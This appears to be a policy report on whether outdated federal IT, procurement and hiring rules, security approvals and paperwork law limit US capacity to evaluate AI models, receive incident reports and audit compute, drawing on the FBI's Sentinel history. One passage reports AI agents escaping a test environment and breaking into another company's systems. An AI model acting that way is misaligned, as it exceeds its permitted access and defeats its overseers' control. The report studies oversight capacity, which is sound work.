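# Legacy government IT and the state's ability to monitor AI

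## What monitoring AI requires of a government

Since 2023, several governments have set up offices to monitor advanced artificial intelligence. Their work consists of three tasks, which this report together calls "monitoring AI". An office may run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It may receive incident reports, which are notices that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Or it may audit compute, the processing power (mostly specialised chips) on which companies train and run AI models, by checking who holds the chips, where they are and what the holders do with them.

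Many of the governments taking on this work depend on legacy systems, which are computer systems still in use although their language, hardware or design is outdated and costly or risky to maintain. A state with decades-old software in its tax office may also struggle to keep track of AI. But an agency with excellent computers could still fail because it cannot hire anyone who understands the models, or because no law obliges companies to answer its questions. To tell these causes of failure apart, one has to know what each task requires.

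### Evaluating models

The models of most concern are frontier models, those among the most capable of their time. Setting such a model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and scoring the results is fairly easy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, described the harder part in a May 2026 cost estimate for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing center. A model's score depends on its scaffolding, the tools and instructions that engineers give it, so evaluators have to try many set-ups before they can trust a low score. Someone then has to read through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved the problem, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed.

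A government can't test an AI model without access to it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access gives a full view of the internals and lets the evaluator retrain the model. Evaluators also need time and information about how the company built and tested the model. UK AISI, the British testing body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025.

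Deeper access to a model gives the agency more to protect. An outsider can work out a model's size and parts of its design from its word probabilities alone, and a version with its refusals switched off would be useful to a criminal. So the agency needs secure computing, with encrypted transfers, accounts that expire, and logs of who opened which file.

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is trying to find. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the model's internals the auditor could access, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was, as a measure of compute. More queries and more compute helped most in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive in catching a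 developer who passes off the answer to one question as the answer to another. In spotting lies by large language models, access to the first hidden layer helped a great deal and access to further layers much less. Some resources can therefore substitute for others, at least in some audits, which complicates any claim that one particular resource is what auditors lack. The exact trade-offs probably do not carry over to frontier models, because two of the three experiments used small classifiers built for the study.

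By IFP's estimates, an evaluation office would spend most of its money on staff. IFP budgets computing power at 8 percent of the cost of staff and overhead, and puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year.

### Receiving incident reports

Testing before release misses some risks. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues point out in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks depend on where and how people use a model and may show up only after release. Incident reporting is meant to catch these.

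According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whoever designs a reporting system has to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must or may file one, and who can see it. There is disagreement about which events should count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that the EU's AI Act mainly covers harm that has already happened, while some researchers want companies to report every near miss as well. The Act gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days to report other cases. A government needs staff on duty to read these reports promptly, or the two-day deadline will achieve little.

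A government also needs a system for receiving and analyzing incident reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) divides such a system into tools for filing reports, filters that separate informative reports from large numbers of spurious ones, and methods of analysis that still work as the number of reports grows. An agency would need a portal, secure storage (the reports may contain trade secrets), a way to identify urgent reports, and analysts who can compare them. The analysts also need data about each incident. Suppose an AI agent, a model that acts on its own through software tools, deletes a hospital's records. To find out why, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), an investigator would want the agent's activity logs, details of the system, and information about the tools it used. Existing incident databases do not contain this information.

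The California report describes reporting as comparatively cheap for the government, since the agency mostly waits for companies to write in. But it also cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, would need billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory reports of cyber incidents. Both may be right, because investigating reports costs much more than receiving them. Sidhu and colleagues stress that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk, so an agency that funds only collection does not gain much.

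### Auditing compute

Frontier models need very large numbers of chips, which, unlike algorithms, an inspector can count. The law already relies on this to some extent. The EU, for example, places extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. But the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report about themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty possible mechanisms, found that none of the three has an independent technical means of checking those figures.

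Some checks would work today. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Classifiers using power, network and processor data have distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them on customers who are hiding their activity. Meters inside the chips would be better, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for the chips to become widespread.

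For now, a compute audit consists largely of checking records and visiting sites. It would center on a register of each advanced chip and everyone who has held it. If a chip goes missing, the last holder on record is responsible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random checks of such a register would probably suffice, because a data center able to train a frontier model needs so many chips that a sample should reveal their diversion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which inspectors would compare the register with factory logs, customs papers and purchase records, then visit the sites. Large sites are hard to hide because the chips give off a great deal of heat.

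So the agency needs a register that it can search by chip, holder and date, a right to see other people's records, and inspectors. Even then, an evader could add older, unregistered chips to registered ones and cross a legal threshold without the regulator's knowledge, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out. The closest the United States has to a chip inspectorate is BIS, the Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices exports of AI chips.

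### Five inputs

All three tasks draw on computer systems, purchasing rules, technical staff, money and legal authority.

Old computer systems are a bigger risk for some monitoring tasks than for others. An evaluation office is usually new and can rent modern machines. Incident reports and chip registers are databases, often kept by agencies that already have databases, so old systems could cause problems there. Replacing these systems is slow, and the US government spends most of its IT budget on keeping existing systems running.

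Purchasing rules decide whether an agency can get modern tools. Pahlka (2024), in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, told a US Senate committee about Jez Humble, a government technologist who tried to buy cloud computing. Cloud customers pay for what they use, so Humble could not name a quantity in advance, and the contracting officer could not invite bids without one. The officer explained that when the government orders 100 sandbags, it gets 100 sandbags. Evaluators of AI models have much the same problem, because nobody knows how much computing the next model will take to test.

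Governments struggle to hire staff for reasons beyond pay. Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, describes the case of Jack Cable, who beat 600 other researchers in a 2017 contest to find security flaws in Pentagon software. When he applied for a job there, a personnel officer rejected his résumé and suggested he sell computers for a few years first. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) notes that many AI experts hold shares or options in AI companies, which federal conflict-of-interest rules may require them to give up even if they serve only a few months.

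How a government funds software matters as well as how much it spends. Governments tend to fund software as a project, with a large sum to build it and little afterwards, so it ages until someone asks for a modernization budget. Pahlka argues that legacy systems are partly a product of this kind of funding, and that a new system bought the same way will also become a legacy system.

Legal authority determines whether a company has to cooperate. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that voluntary arrangements are flexible but depend on goodwill, and may leave a government knowing most about the companies friendliest to it.

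### The argument from state capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to achieve its own policy goals. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, argues that in the United States it has declined, and that rules about AI will disappoint for that reason. Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. A law achieves its aim only if some agency can carry it out.
2. Whether the agency can do so depends on having enough competent people, and on how much of their time the rules consume.
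3. Rules harden as they pass down a hierarchy, because each layer is safer applying them literally than using judgement. This is the "cascade of rigidity".
4. So new mandates, laid on an agency that is already short of people, add to the burden without adding to the ability.

The conclusion is that legislators should first build capacity, by hiring people and removing rules.

The third step is the best illustrated. A federal security law lets software teams choose from some three hundred controls, but Pahlka reports that teams routinely have to implement all of them because no official above them wants to have approved an omission. The evidence that people make the difference is thinner. She contrasts a tax-filing tool that users liked, built by an in-house team at the Internal Revenue Service, with the Education Department's botched student-aid form, which came through traditional contracts.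 The contrast is suggestive, but it covers only two cases. Pahlka also says that her subject is the government's own use of AI, not its regulation of companies. Extending her argument to monitoring requires the modest further assumption that an office that tests models hires and buys under many of the same rules.

Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, a paper from the research group Forethought, gets to a similar place by another road:

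1. Companies are adopting AI faster than the US government.
2. The causes will persist: scarce technical talent, poor funding and convoluted procurement, outdated IT, weak incentives to try anything new, and legal burdens.
3. The gap will widen, since skill in using AI builds on itself.
4. Advanced AI will produce problems too fast and too technical for ordinary levels of government competence.
5. A government that has not adopted AI will therefore be unable to respond, and AI companies will in effect regulate themselves.

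Some data supports the first premise. For instance, private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to be related to AI. The fourth and fifth premises are forecasts, and the argument depends mostly on them. Using AI and overseeing it are different activities, and an agency might oversee AI well while using rather little of it. Old IT is one cause among several in the argument, and Vaintrob does not say how much of the gap it explains.

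People with quite different politics agree on the general problem. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief from the conservative America First Policy Institute, also complains that the government lacked the staff and technical capacity to anticipate AI trends. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) agrees that most governments struggle to build and keep the expertise, but concludes that private auditors should do most of the work.

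### The objection from willingness

The main objection is that governments monitor AI poorly because they do not much want to, or because they have not given themselves the power to do so. If so, better databases and more engineers will change little.

In October 2023 a US executive order required companies training models above a compute threshold to report to the government, and it also placed duties on large cloud providers. Ansari reads the episode as evidence that such reporting is administratively workable. The order ended because a new president revoked it in January 2025, not because of the state of the government's computers.

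A government also needs the legal power to obtain information, as a case from 2026 shows. AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's reporting law did not apply, because its definition of a critical safety incident did not cover what had happened, so a state agency would have had no right to a report however good its software was.

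Still, will and capacity are more closely linked than the objection suggests. Stein and colleagues observe that mandatory reporting works well only if the government knows enough to ask for the right information, and that knowledge depends on staff. Will can also change faster than capacity, since a crisis can change a legislature's mind in a week, while hiring and training a team takes far longer. Vaintrob concedes that poor judgement and political polarization matter too. A shortage of either will or capacity can probably stop an agency, and one has to look at each agency to see which did.

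### A test for the binding constraint

A constraint is *binding* if relieving it alone would have changed the result.

A hypothetical agency receives 200 incident reports a month. Its new database can hold a million, but its two analysts can each read only 20 a month with proper care, so 160 go unread. Because the constraint is staff, doubling the size of the database would still leave 160 unread, while adding eight analysts would let the agency read every report.

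Which constraint matters most depends on the result the government wants. If it wants to learn about near misses, and the law does not require companies to report them, then ten analysts will read all 200 reports and learn nothing about near misses. In that case the constraint is legal authority. The reason the agency had only two analysts also matters. It may have had no budget for more, in which case the constraint was money. Or it may have had the budget but lost its candidates to a hiring process that, by Pahlka's account, can easily take nine months or longer, in which case more money alone would have changed nothing.

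The test also does not always identify exactly one constraint. If the agency has no analysts and a database that nobody can search, fixing either problem alone achieves nothing, so it has to fix both. When one resource can substitute for another, as Goyal and colleagues found for some audits, more of either would improve the result, so both count as binding.

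## Federal legacy systems and the attempts to replace them

If old computers keep the US government from monitoring AI, it matters how old they are and how quickly agencies replace them. In 2019 and 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed the federal systems most in need of replacement.

### GAO's two lists

GAO's *Information Technology* (2019) ranked 65 systems submitted by 24 large agencies and singled out ten. The ten were between about 8 and 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run. By February 2025 the agencies had replaced three. Those three belonged to the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 'critical' legacy IT systems* (2025). Health and Human Services expected to need another ten years to replace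 its system, and Homeland Security had no date for replacing its own.

GAO published the second review, *Information Technology* (2025), in July. Its auditors asked each of the same 24 agencies for its three worst systems, received 69, and scored them on 16 attributes such as age, running costs and security risk. The table shows the eleven with the worst scores. GAO considers a modernization plan complete if it includes dates, a description of the work, and arrangements for the old system once the new one is running.

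| Agency | Age in years | Outdated language | Vendor support | Replacement plan | Planned finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 60 | Yes | Yes | None | – |
| Treasury (system 9) | 59 | Yes | Yes | Incomplete | – |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Yes | Incomplete | – |
| Treasury (system 10) | 51 | Yes | Yes | Incomplete | – |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | No | Complete | December 2028 |
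| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | Yes | Incomplete | 2031 |
| Transportation | 31 | Yes | No | Incomplete | 2030 |
| Commerce | 30 | No | Unknown | Incomplete | – |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | No | Complete | September 2026 |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | Yes | None | – |
| Interior | 23 | Yes | No | Complete | August 2027 |

Seven of the eleven systems run with known security flaws, and the Environmental Protection Agency cannot fix the flaws in its system without replacing it. Agencies have started replacing seven of the eight systems whose plans are missing or incomplete. GAO withheld the systems' names to avoid giving hackers a list of targets. In the GAO podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), the agency's Kevin Walsh said only that the systems deal with things like tax processing, finance, biometrics, and the control of dams and power plants.

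The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, and agencies typically report that about 80 percent of it goes to operating and maintaining existing systems. That share includes modern systems as well as old ones, so an agency that had replaced everything last year would still spend most of its IT money on running the new systems. An old system may also run on newer hardware. One Treasury system on the 2019 list was 51 years old, but its oldest hardware was four years old. The Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that replacing some systems would cost more than keeping them.

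Still, some of these systems fail, and the damage can be large. In June 2015, a hardware failure stopped the State Department from processing visas for 13 days and left a backlog of 650,000.

GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025) reports that GAO has made 1,881 recommendations for improving agencies' IT management since 2010. By January 2025, agencies had not carried out 463 of them, about a quarter. Among the 69 that GAO considered most important, nearly half were still outstanding. One of these, from 2016, asks the White House budget office (OMB) to make agencies identify the systems they need to replace. OMB never did, so in 2025 GAO asked Congress to require plans by law. Congress had not acted by February 2026. MeriTalk reports that OMB has also stopped holding the yearly reviews of agencies' IT that the law requires, citing a lack of resources.

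### Why replacements fail

To replace an old system, an agency has to find out what the system does, pay for a new one over several years, build it, move the work to it, and switch the old one off. Projects go wrong at each of these stages.

Projects to replace old systems often run into trouble when they try to find out what those systems do. Over decades, programmers add rules for new laws and odd cases, and the code may become the only complete record of them. Suppose a pension program contains a rule for widows who remarried before 1979. If the manual omits it, a team working from the manual will build a system that pays those widows the wrong amount, and nobody will notice until they complain. The FBI had a version of this problem in the early 2000s. Glenn A. Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general, told a Senate subcommittee in 2005 that the bureau had no overall blueprint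 of its IT and had to reverse-engineer its own systems before it could write down what the new ones should do (*Statement of Glenn A. Fine*).

Replacing the old systems also gets harder with delay, because the people who could explain the code are leaving. Many of the systems use COBOL, a business language from 1959, or assembly language, which is harder to write and may run only on the type of computer it was written for. The Social Security Administration had to rehire retired employees to maintain its COBOL systems. At the Internal Revenue Service, a shortage of people with such skills put the operation of the tax systems at risk and slowed their replacement, because both jobs need the same few people.

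Funding is another obstacle, because Congress votes most budgets a year at a time and a replacement can take ten years. The State Department began replacing its passport and visa systems in 2018, using income from application fees, and fell behind when the pandemic cut the number of applicants, according to GAO's *Federal Efforts to Update Old IT are Years Behind Schedule* (2025). In 2017 Congress tried to ease the problem by creating the Technology Modernization Fund, from which agencies can borrow to replace old systems. The fund approved $20 million for the housing department to modernize a mainframe and five COBOL programs, which would otherwise have waited several years. It has also made an award for AI testing. The law that created the fund also let agencies set up their own modernization funds, but OMB staff told GAO that it did not give agencies the authority to transfer money into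 them.

Agencies have also tended to use a method often called "waterfall", in which officials write down everything the system must do before a contractor builds it, and users see it at the end. If the officials misunderstood the work, they find out after spending most of the money. Veterans Affairs tried and failed three times between 2001 and 2018 to replace its health records system. It paused the fourth attempt in 2023, after clinicians and other users of the first installations raised concerns. The Federal Aviation Administration's attempt to replace its voice communication systems failed in 2018, and the agency expects to finish the next attempt in 2035.

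Even a new system that works saves little money if the agency can't turn off the old one. Walsh calls paying to maintain both "the last thing we want". Agencies have made full arrangements to shut down only three of the eleven systems. The Navy, by contrast, has retired at least 11 old financial systems and saved more than $100 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Navy to Address Gaps in Navy Financial System Migration*. Modernization often fails, but agencies gave GAO 94 examples of successful modernization in 2019.

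### The FBI's Virtual Case File and Sentinel

The FBI's attempt to replace its case files is the closest parallel to building a database of AI incidents. In both, people in many places file reports, some of them sensitive, and the system is valuable because it lets an analyst connect one report with another.

In 1995 the FBI introduced Automated Case Support. *How the FBI blew $1 billion on an efficiency project* (Lerner, 2026) reports that simple tasks required dozens of typed commands, so many agents left the work to junior staff or avoided the system altogether. Paper remained the official record, and an agent who wanted a file from another office had to fill in a request and wait for a courier. Before the September 11, 2001, attacks, the FBI had information about the attackers' entry into the country and their dealings with flight schools, but it was in separate offices.

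By then the bureau had started a modernization program called Trilogy, with a budget of $380 million. Two parts of it supplied computers and networks. For the third, the case management software, the FBI hired the contractor SAIC in June 2001. After the attacks it decided to replace the old software instead of improving it, and ordered a new system called the Virtual Case File. The requirements took six months to write and filled more than 800 pages. The FBI then asked for more than 400 changes in one year, each requiring paperwork and meetings. When SAIC delivered the software in December 2003, the search function did not work, and the FBI rejected the software. A smaller version also failed in tests. The bureau gave up in March 2005, after spending three years and $170 million on the project, according to the Department of Justice OIG's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Pre-Acquisition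 Planning* (2006).

The FBI did receive the rest of Trilogy, though late and well over budget. By April 2004 it had 22,251 new workstations, 475 new servers and a new network, all working, but its agents still could not search their case files properly.

Fine put most of the blame on the FBI's management. The requirements were vague and kept growing. The contract paid the contractors whether or not they met the schedule. Fifteen people had held the key IT jobs in a little over three years, five of them as chief information officer or acting chief. To address these problems, the FBI imposed much more discipline on its next attempt, called Sentinel.

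Lockheed Martin won the contract for the FBI's Sentinel system in March 2006. The project had a budget of $425 million and was due to be finished in four phases by December 2009. The first phase, which produced more than 20,000 pages of documentation, put a useful modern interface on top of the old systems, and staff across the bureau used it from June 2007. The second phase produced software that lacked necessary forms and could delete hours of a user's work. By 2010 the FBI had spent $405 million, and outside auditors estimated that finishing would take until 2016 and cost another $351 million.

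In September 2010 the FBI took Sentinel away from Lockheed Martin. A few bureau employees had been building an unofficial prototype and had shown it to executives. The bureau cut the team from hundreds of people to about 40, fewer than half of whom wrote software. The team released small pieces to real users and showed executives the working product every two weeks instead of a status report. The Department of Justice OIG reported that the FBI planned to finish by September 2011 for about $32.6 million. The FBI launched Sentinel in July 2012, late again but four years earlier than auditors had predicted under the old approach.

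Nextgov's *FBI agents stymied by Sentinel search function* (2014) reports a survey in which 59 percent of Sentinel users said they got the search results they needed only sometimes, rarely or never. According to The Fiscal Times, agents told the inspector general that a search might return too many results to read, or none at all for a document they knew existed. Staff also spent longer filling in fields so that others could find their records. Search problems like these could make an AI incident database of little use even if it accepted every report on time, because analysts would often be looking for reports that describe the same failure in different words.

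Fine thought the FBI had failed to pin down its requirements, while Lerner thinks that trying to pin them down was the mistake, since nobody could know what agents needed until agents had used something. Sentinel supports Lerner's view, because the FBI tried the stricter approach there and failed again. But the bureau changed its method, staff and contractor at the same time, and the small team inherited a working network and lessons from years of earlier work, so this one project is not enough to tell which of these mattered most.

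The disagreement affects how to read GAO's lists, in which missing plans count as a main defect. In *Sentinel, or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk*, the second half of the same study, Lerner (2026) counts at least 18 bodies that oversaw the two projects. GAO, one of the 18, mostly praised the FBI's planning for the Virtual Case File and did not predict the failure in any published report. Congress made matters worse by ordering the FBI to divide the remaining work on Sentinel into packages of at most four months, each with a fixed cost and dates.

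Judging by GAO's own lists, a complete plan looks like a weak predictor of success, though ten systems are too few to settle the question. In 2019 only two of the ten systems had complete plans, one at the Defense Department and one at the Interior Department. By 2025 Defense had finished replacing its system, but Interior's was still on the list. The other two agencies that finished, the Small Business Administration and the Office of Personnel Management, had incomplete plans. GAO OIG's *Information Technology Modernization* (2026) found that GAO itself paid $1 million in 2021 for a five-year plan to modernize its IT, dropped the plan less than 18 months later, and did not document why.

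The FBI's main constraint seems to have been a lack of technical staff, together with rules and habits that had kept such people from doing the work. Sentinel started to work once the bureau had its own engineers and let them build in small steps. Money was probably not the main constraint, since Congress raised Trilogy's budget from $380 million to $581 million and then paid for Sentinel. Old hardware was not either, because the bureau replaced it in 2004 and the case files stayed as they were.

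### Which of these systems AI monitoring uses

Judging by what Walsh said about them, the systems on GAO's 2025 list have little to do with AI monitoring, since testing a model or reading an incident report doesn't require a tax mainframe.

The possible exception is the 30-year-old system at the Commerce Department. GAO says that three Commerce bureaus each manage their own hardware for it, and one of them is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's model-testing center. GAO does not say what the system does, but it is probably the department's old accounting software, because Department of Commerce OIG's *The BAS Program Needs to Increase* (2022) describes "aging, expensive, and highly customized financial systems" that are also spread across three bureaus.

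If that is right, the old system affects how NIST pays its bills. Commerce has been moving its bureaus to a replacement one at a time. BIS, the chip-export agency, has used the new accounting system since 2023, according to the Department of Commerce's *Business Applications Solution (BAS)*. When the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration switched in October 2023, the new system did not fully work for several weeks, and invoices and travel claims piled up, according to GovCIO Media's *Commerce Unifies Financial Systems With BAS Cloud Platform*. NIST was due to switch in October 2026. A similar backlog could affect a testing center, for instance if a cloud company went unpaid, but that would be a nuisance lasting weeks.

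The list covers only the worst systems that agencies chose to submit, so some old and troublesome systems, such as BIS's export-control systems, don't appear on it. Old IT can also hurt monitoring indirectly, by using up money and engineers that an agency could have spent on something new. The size of this effect varies by agency, and the government-wide figure of 80 percent doesn't measure it for any one of them.

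The FBI's experience is more relevant than the list because it involved building a new database rather than owning an old one. An agency with no legacy system that starts collecting AI incident reports could still write 800 pages of requirements, hire one contractor, and find out three years later that the search function doesn't work.

### Whether AI makes replacement cheap

Most of this history predates AI models that can write large programs by themselves. In 2026, software companies began using such models to rewrite existing software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), GitHub rebuilt the software behind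 its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work, and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Even at a hundred times GitHub's AI bill, a government project would cost $12 million, which is less than the housing department needed for its mainframe and five COBOL programs.

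It depends largely on whether a computer can check the result. Bun's 535,000 lines in 11 days come to almost 49,000 lines a day, far too many for one supervisor to read carefully. At that speed, engineers have to rely on automatic tests that give the old and new programs the same input and compare the outputs. When the outputs differ, the AI agent looks for the cause, corrects the new code and reruns the comparison. It can repeat this thousands of times without asking anyone. The old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write down its rules first, and the remarried widows get the right pension as long as some of them are in the test data.

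Some government systems should suit this well. A tax program uses records to calculate amounts, and the agency has decades of both. AI could also partly make up for the shortage of COBOL programmers by explaining the old code to people who never learned the language.

But government agencies often lack several things that make the checking easy at a software company. An agency needs a spare copy of the old system to test against, which is hard to set up if the program runs only on hardware that the manufacturer no longer supports. It also needs realistic test data, and the most realistic data are people's tax and medical records, which it can't simply hand to an AI company. If a rule applies only at the end of the fiscal year, or only to a few dozen people, a month of matching outputs doesn't show whether the replacement handles it correctly. Tests also have to include or imitate the other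 agencies' systems that exchange data with the old one.

Matching the old program is sometimes the wrong goal. FBI agents avoided Automated Case Support, and they would have avoided a perfect copy made by AI too. The bureau needed software that worked differently, and only its users could judge whether it did. AI can also speed up this testing, because a team can show users a new version every day instead of every two weeks, but someone still has to show them each version, understand their complaints and decide what to change. More than half the people on the team that finished Sentinel did not write software.

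AI probably eases the shortage of programmers and makes translating old code much cheaper wherever an agency can test the result. It does little about yearly budgets or officials who never switch off the old system. If an agency can now get replacement code for almost nothing, those two problems will account for a larger share of the delay.

AI also makes it riskier to leave old systems alone, because it finds security flaws quickly and each flaw needs a patch. In November 2026, a string of outages hit companies and US agencies within a week, including the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, November 2026). The government said it had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by an attack, and the article does not attribute them to old equipment. But the director of national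 intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, since a hurried patch can break things.

An agency with a supported system can choose between installing a patch quickly and testing it first. Four of the eleven systems on GAO's list have hardware or software that the vendor no longer supports, so there may be no patch for those parts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission dealt with this by disconnecting computers with unsupported software from its other networks. That would not work for a portal that receives AI incident reports, because the companies need to reach it.

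## US rules for buying tools, approving software and collecting data

Even an agency with modern computers can wait months before it monitors any AI, because federal law regulates how it buys and secures tools and collects information from companies. Suppose a team at a civilian agency decides in early January 2027 to test a new frontier model in February. The team needs four approvals to rent computing power from a commercial cloud company, pay an outside firm to help design the tests, and send every frontier developer the same questionnaire about its safety practices.

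| What the team needs | Main legal basis | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A contract with the outside firm and the cloud company | Competition in Contracting Act (1984), Federal Acquisition Regulation | The agency's contracting officer |
| Approval of the cloud service | FedRAMP Authorization Act (2022) | FedRAMP, a security program of the General Services Administration |
| Authority to operate its own test system | Federal Information Security Modernization Act (2014) | A senior official at the agency |
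| Clearance of the questionnaire | Paperwork Reduction Act (1995) | A review office in the White House budget office (OMB) |

### Hiring the contractor

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the rulebook for most federal purchases. An agency generally has to let any qualified company compete. It writes down what it needs, publishes a request for offers, scores the offers against announced criteria, and signs a contract. The agency can skip the competition if only one company can do the work or the need is urgent, but the contracting officer has to justify that in writing.

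The time it takes to award a contract depends heavily on the contract's size. In 2024, GAO reported how long the Defense Department took from requesting offers to making an award. In fiscal year 2022, the median was 29 days for contracts and orders worth between $250,000 and $50 million, and 255 days for larger ones. Since 2019, the smaller purchases had become a week faster and the larger ones 70 days slower.

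A contract to help test one model would almost certainly cost less than $50 million, so the 29-day figure is the relevant one. But it counts only the time after the agency asks for offers, and the team may already have spent weeks on its requirements by then. The figure also includes orders under existing contracts, which tend to be quicker than new ones, and a civilian agency may be slower than the Defense Department. Still, federal buying is probably faster now than its reputation suggests. In 1995, GAO found that federal IT contracts under $250,000 took an average of 158 days to award, and those of $25 million or more took 669.

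The competition rules make it harder for officials to steer money to their friends. That matters in AI testing, where few firms can do the work and some also work for the developers. The usual complaint about the rules is that a buyer has to describe in advance what it wants, as in Humble's attempt to buy cloud computing.

### Approving the cloud and the test system

FedRAMP checks the security of a cloud service once, so that every agency can reuse the result. It covers only unclassified information. A senior official at the team's own agency then has to accept in writing the risk of running the whole set-up, including the test software, user accounts and data. Officials call this decision an authority to operate. The team can rely on FedRAMP's review for the cloud service, but it has to document everything it adds. At this stage, teams also face the three hundred security controls that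 Pahlka describes.

The largest cloud companies got their FedRAMP approvals years ago, so a team that needs only rented processors doesn't have to wait for one, but a team that wants a young company's evaluation software may have to. FedRAMP (2025) says it was "in crisis" in late 2024. It had approved just over 350 services in 13 years. Nearly 90 were waiting, and it planned to finish 50 in the coming year. The final review alone took more than a year and sometimes almost two. A new company that found an agency willing to sponsor it could expect the whole process to take two to three years.

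FedRAMP then moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog and approved 144 services in fiscal year 2025. The General Services Administration announced that it had cut the time for authorizations from over a year to about five weeks (GSA, 2025). That figure covers only the last stage, FedRAMP's own review of an agency's authorization, which typically takes "under five weeks" (FedRAMP, 2025). The company's preparation, its search for a sponsor and the agency's assessment all come before that review.

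A newer process, FedRAMP 20x, is meant to shorten those earlier stages. Companies supply measurements of their security, which software can largely check, instead of long written descriptions. The older FedRAMP route closes in June 2027 (Bennet, 2026, *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*). The first full certification under 20x did not come until more than 17 months after the process was announced (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). By early November 2026, seven services had the entry-level certificate, and one, from the AI company Perplexity, had the certificate for ordinary agency-wide use. ChatGPT had a pilot version of the agency-wide certificate, and nearly 100 products, some of them Anthropic's, had started the process.

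Some of the delay comes from a lack of staff. In the first pilot, FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13 of 26 applications. Its *20x Phase 1 Recap* attributes this to unexpected demand and the government shutdown of October and November 2025. The program began that fiscal year with nearly ten unfilled full-time jobs and a hiring freeze, and named hiring as its biggest risk.

No government-wide figures seem to exist on how long it takes to get an authority to operate. People who have been through the process often say it takes many months. They may well be right, but nobody has shown how typical their experience is.

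There is a good case for the security rules here, because a testing office may hold a version of a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests, and some agencies do neglect cloud security. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GAO found that the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration had not fully carried out continuous monitoring and incident response for their cloud services. But FedRAMP concedes that its old requirements pushed companies into building separate government versions of their products, which were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. This is a problem for evaluators, who usually want to test the version the public is using.

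### Clearing the questionnaire

The questionnaire will probably take longest. The Paperwork Reduction Act applies when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more "persons", including companies, within 12 months, even if answering is voluntary. The agency has to publish its plan and take public comments for 60 days. It then sends the questionnaire to OMB's review office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which has another 60 days to decide. If the team published its plan on January 4, comments would close on March 5, and the office could take until May 4 even if the team dealt with every comment immediately. An agency can request an emergency review, but it needs a reason such as likely harm to the public.

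There may be fewer than ten frontier developers, but the Act could still apply to the team's questions. Under the eCFR's *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), the regulation that implements the Act, questions addressed to all or a substantial majority of an industry are presumed to reach ten or more persons. If there were only seven developers, the team could try to rebut the presumption by showing this. It would then have to count any independent entity to which a developer is likely to pass the questions, including separately incorporated subsidiaries. If each of the seven had one such subsidiary, the total would be fourteen and the Act would apply. Employees who help to write the answers don't count.

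If the team instead put the same questions into a binding rule for all developers, the number of developers would not matter, because the regulation treats any rule of general applicability as reaching ten persons. Paying the contractor to send the questionnaire would not avoid the Act, which also covers surveys that an agency sponsors.

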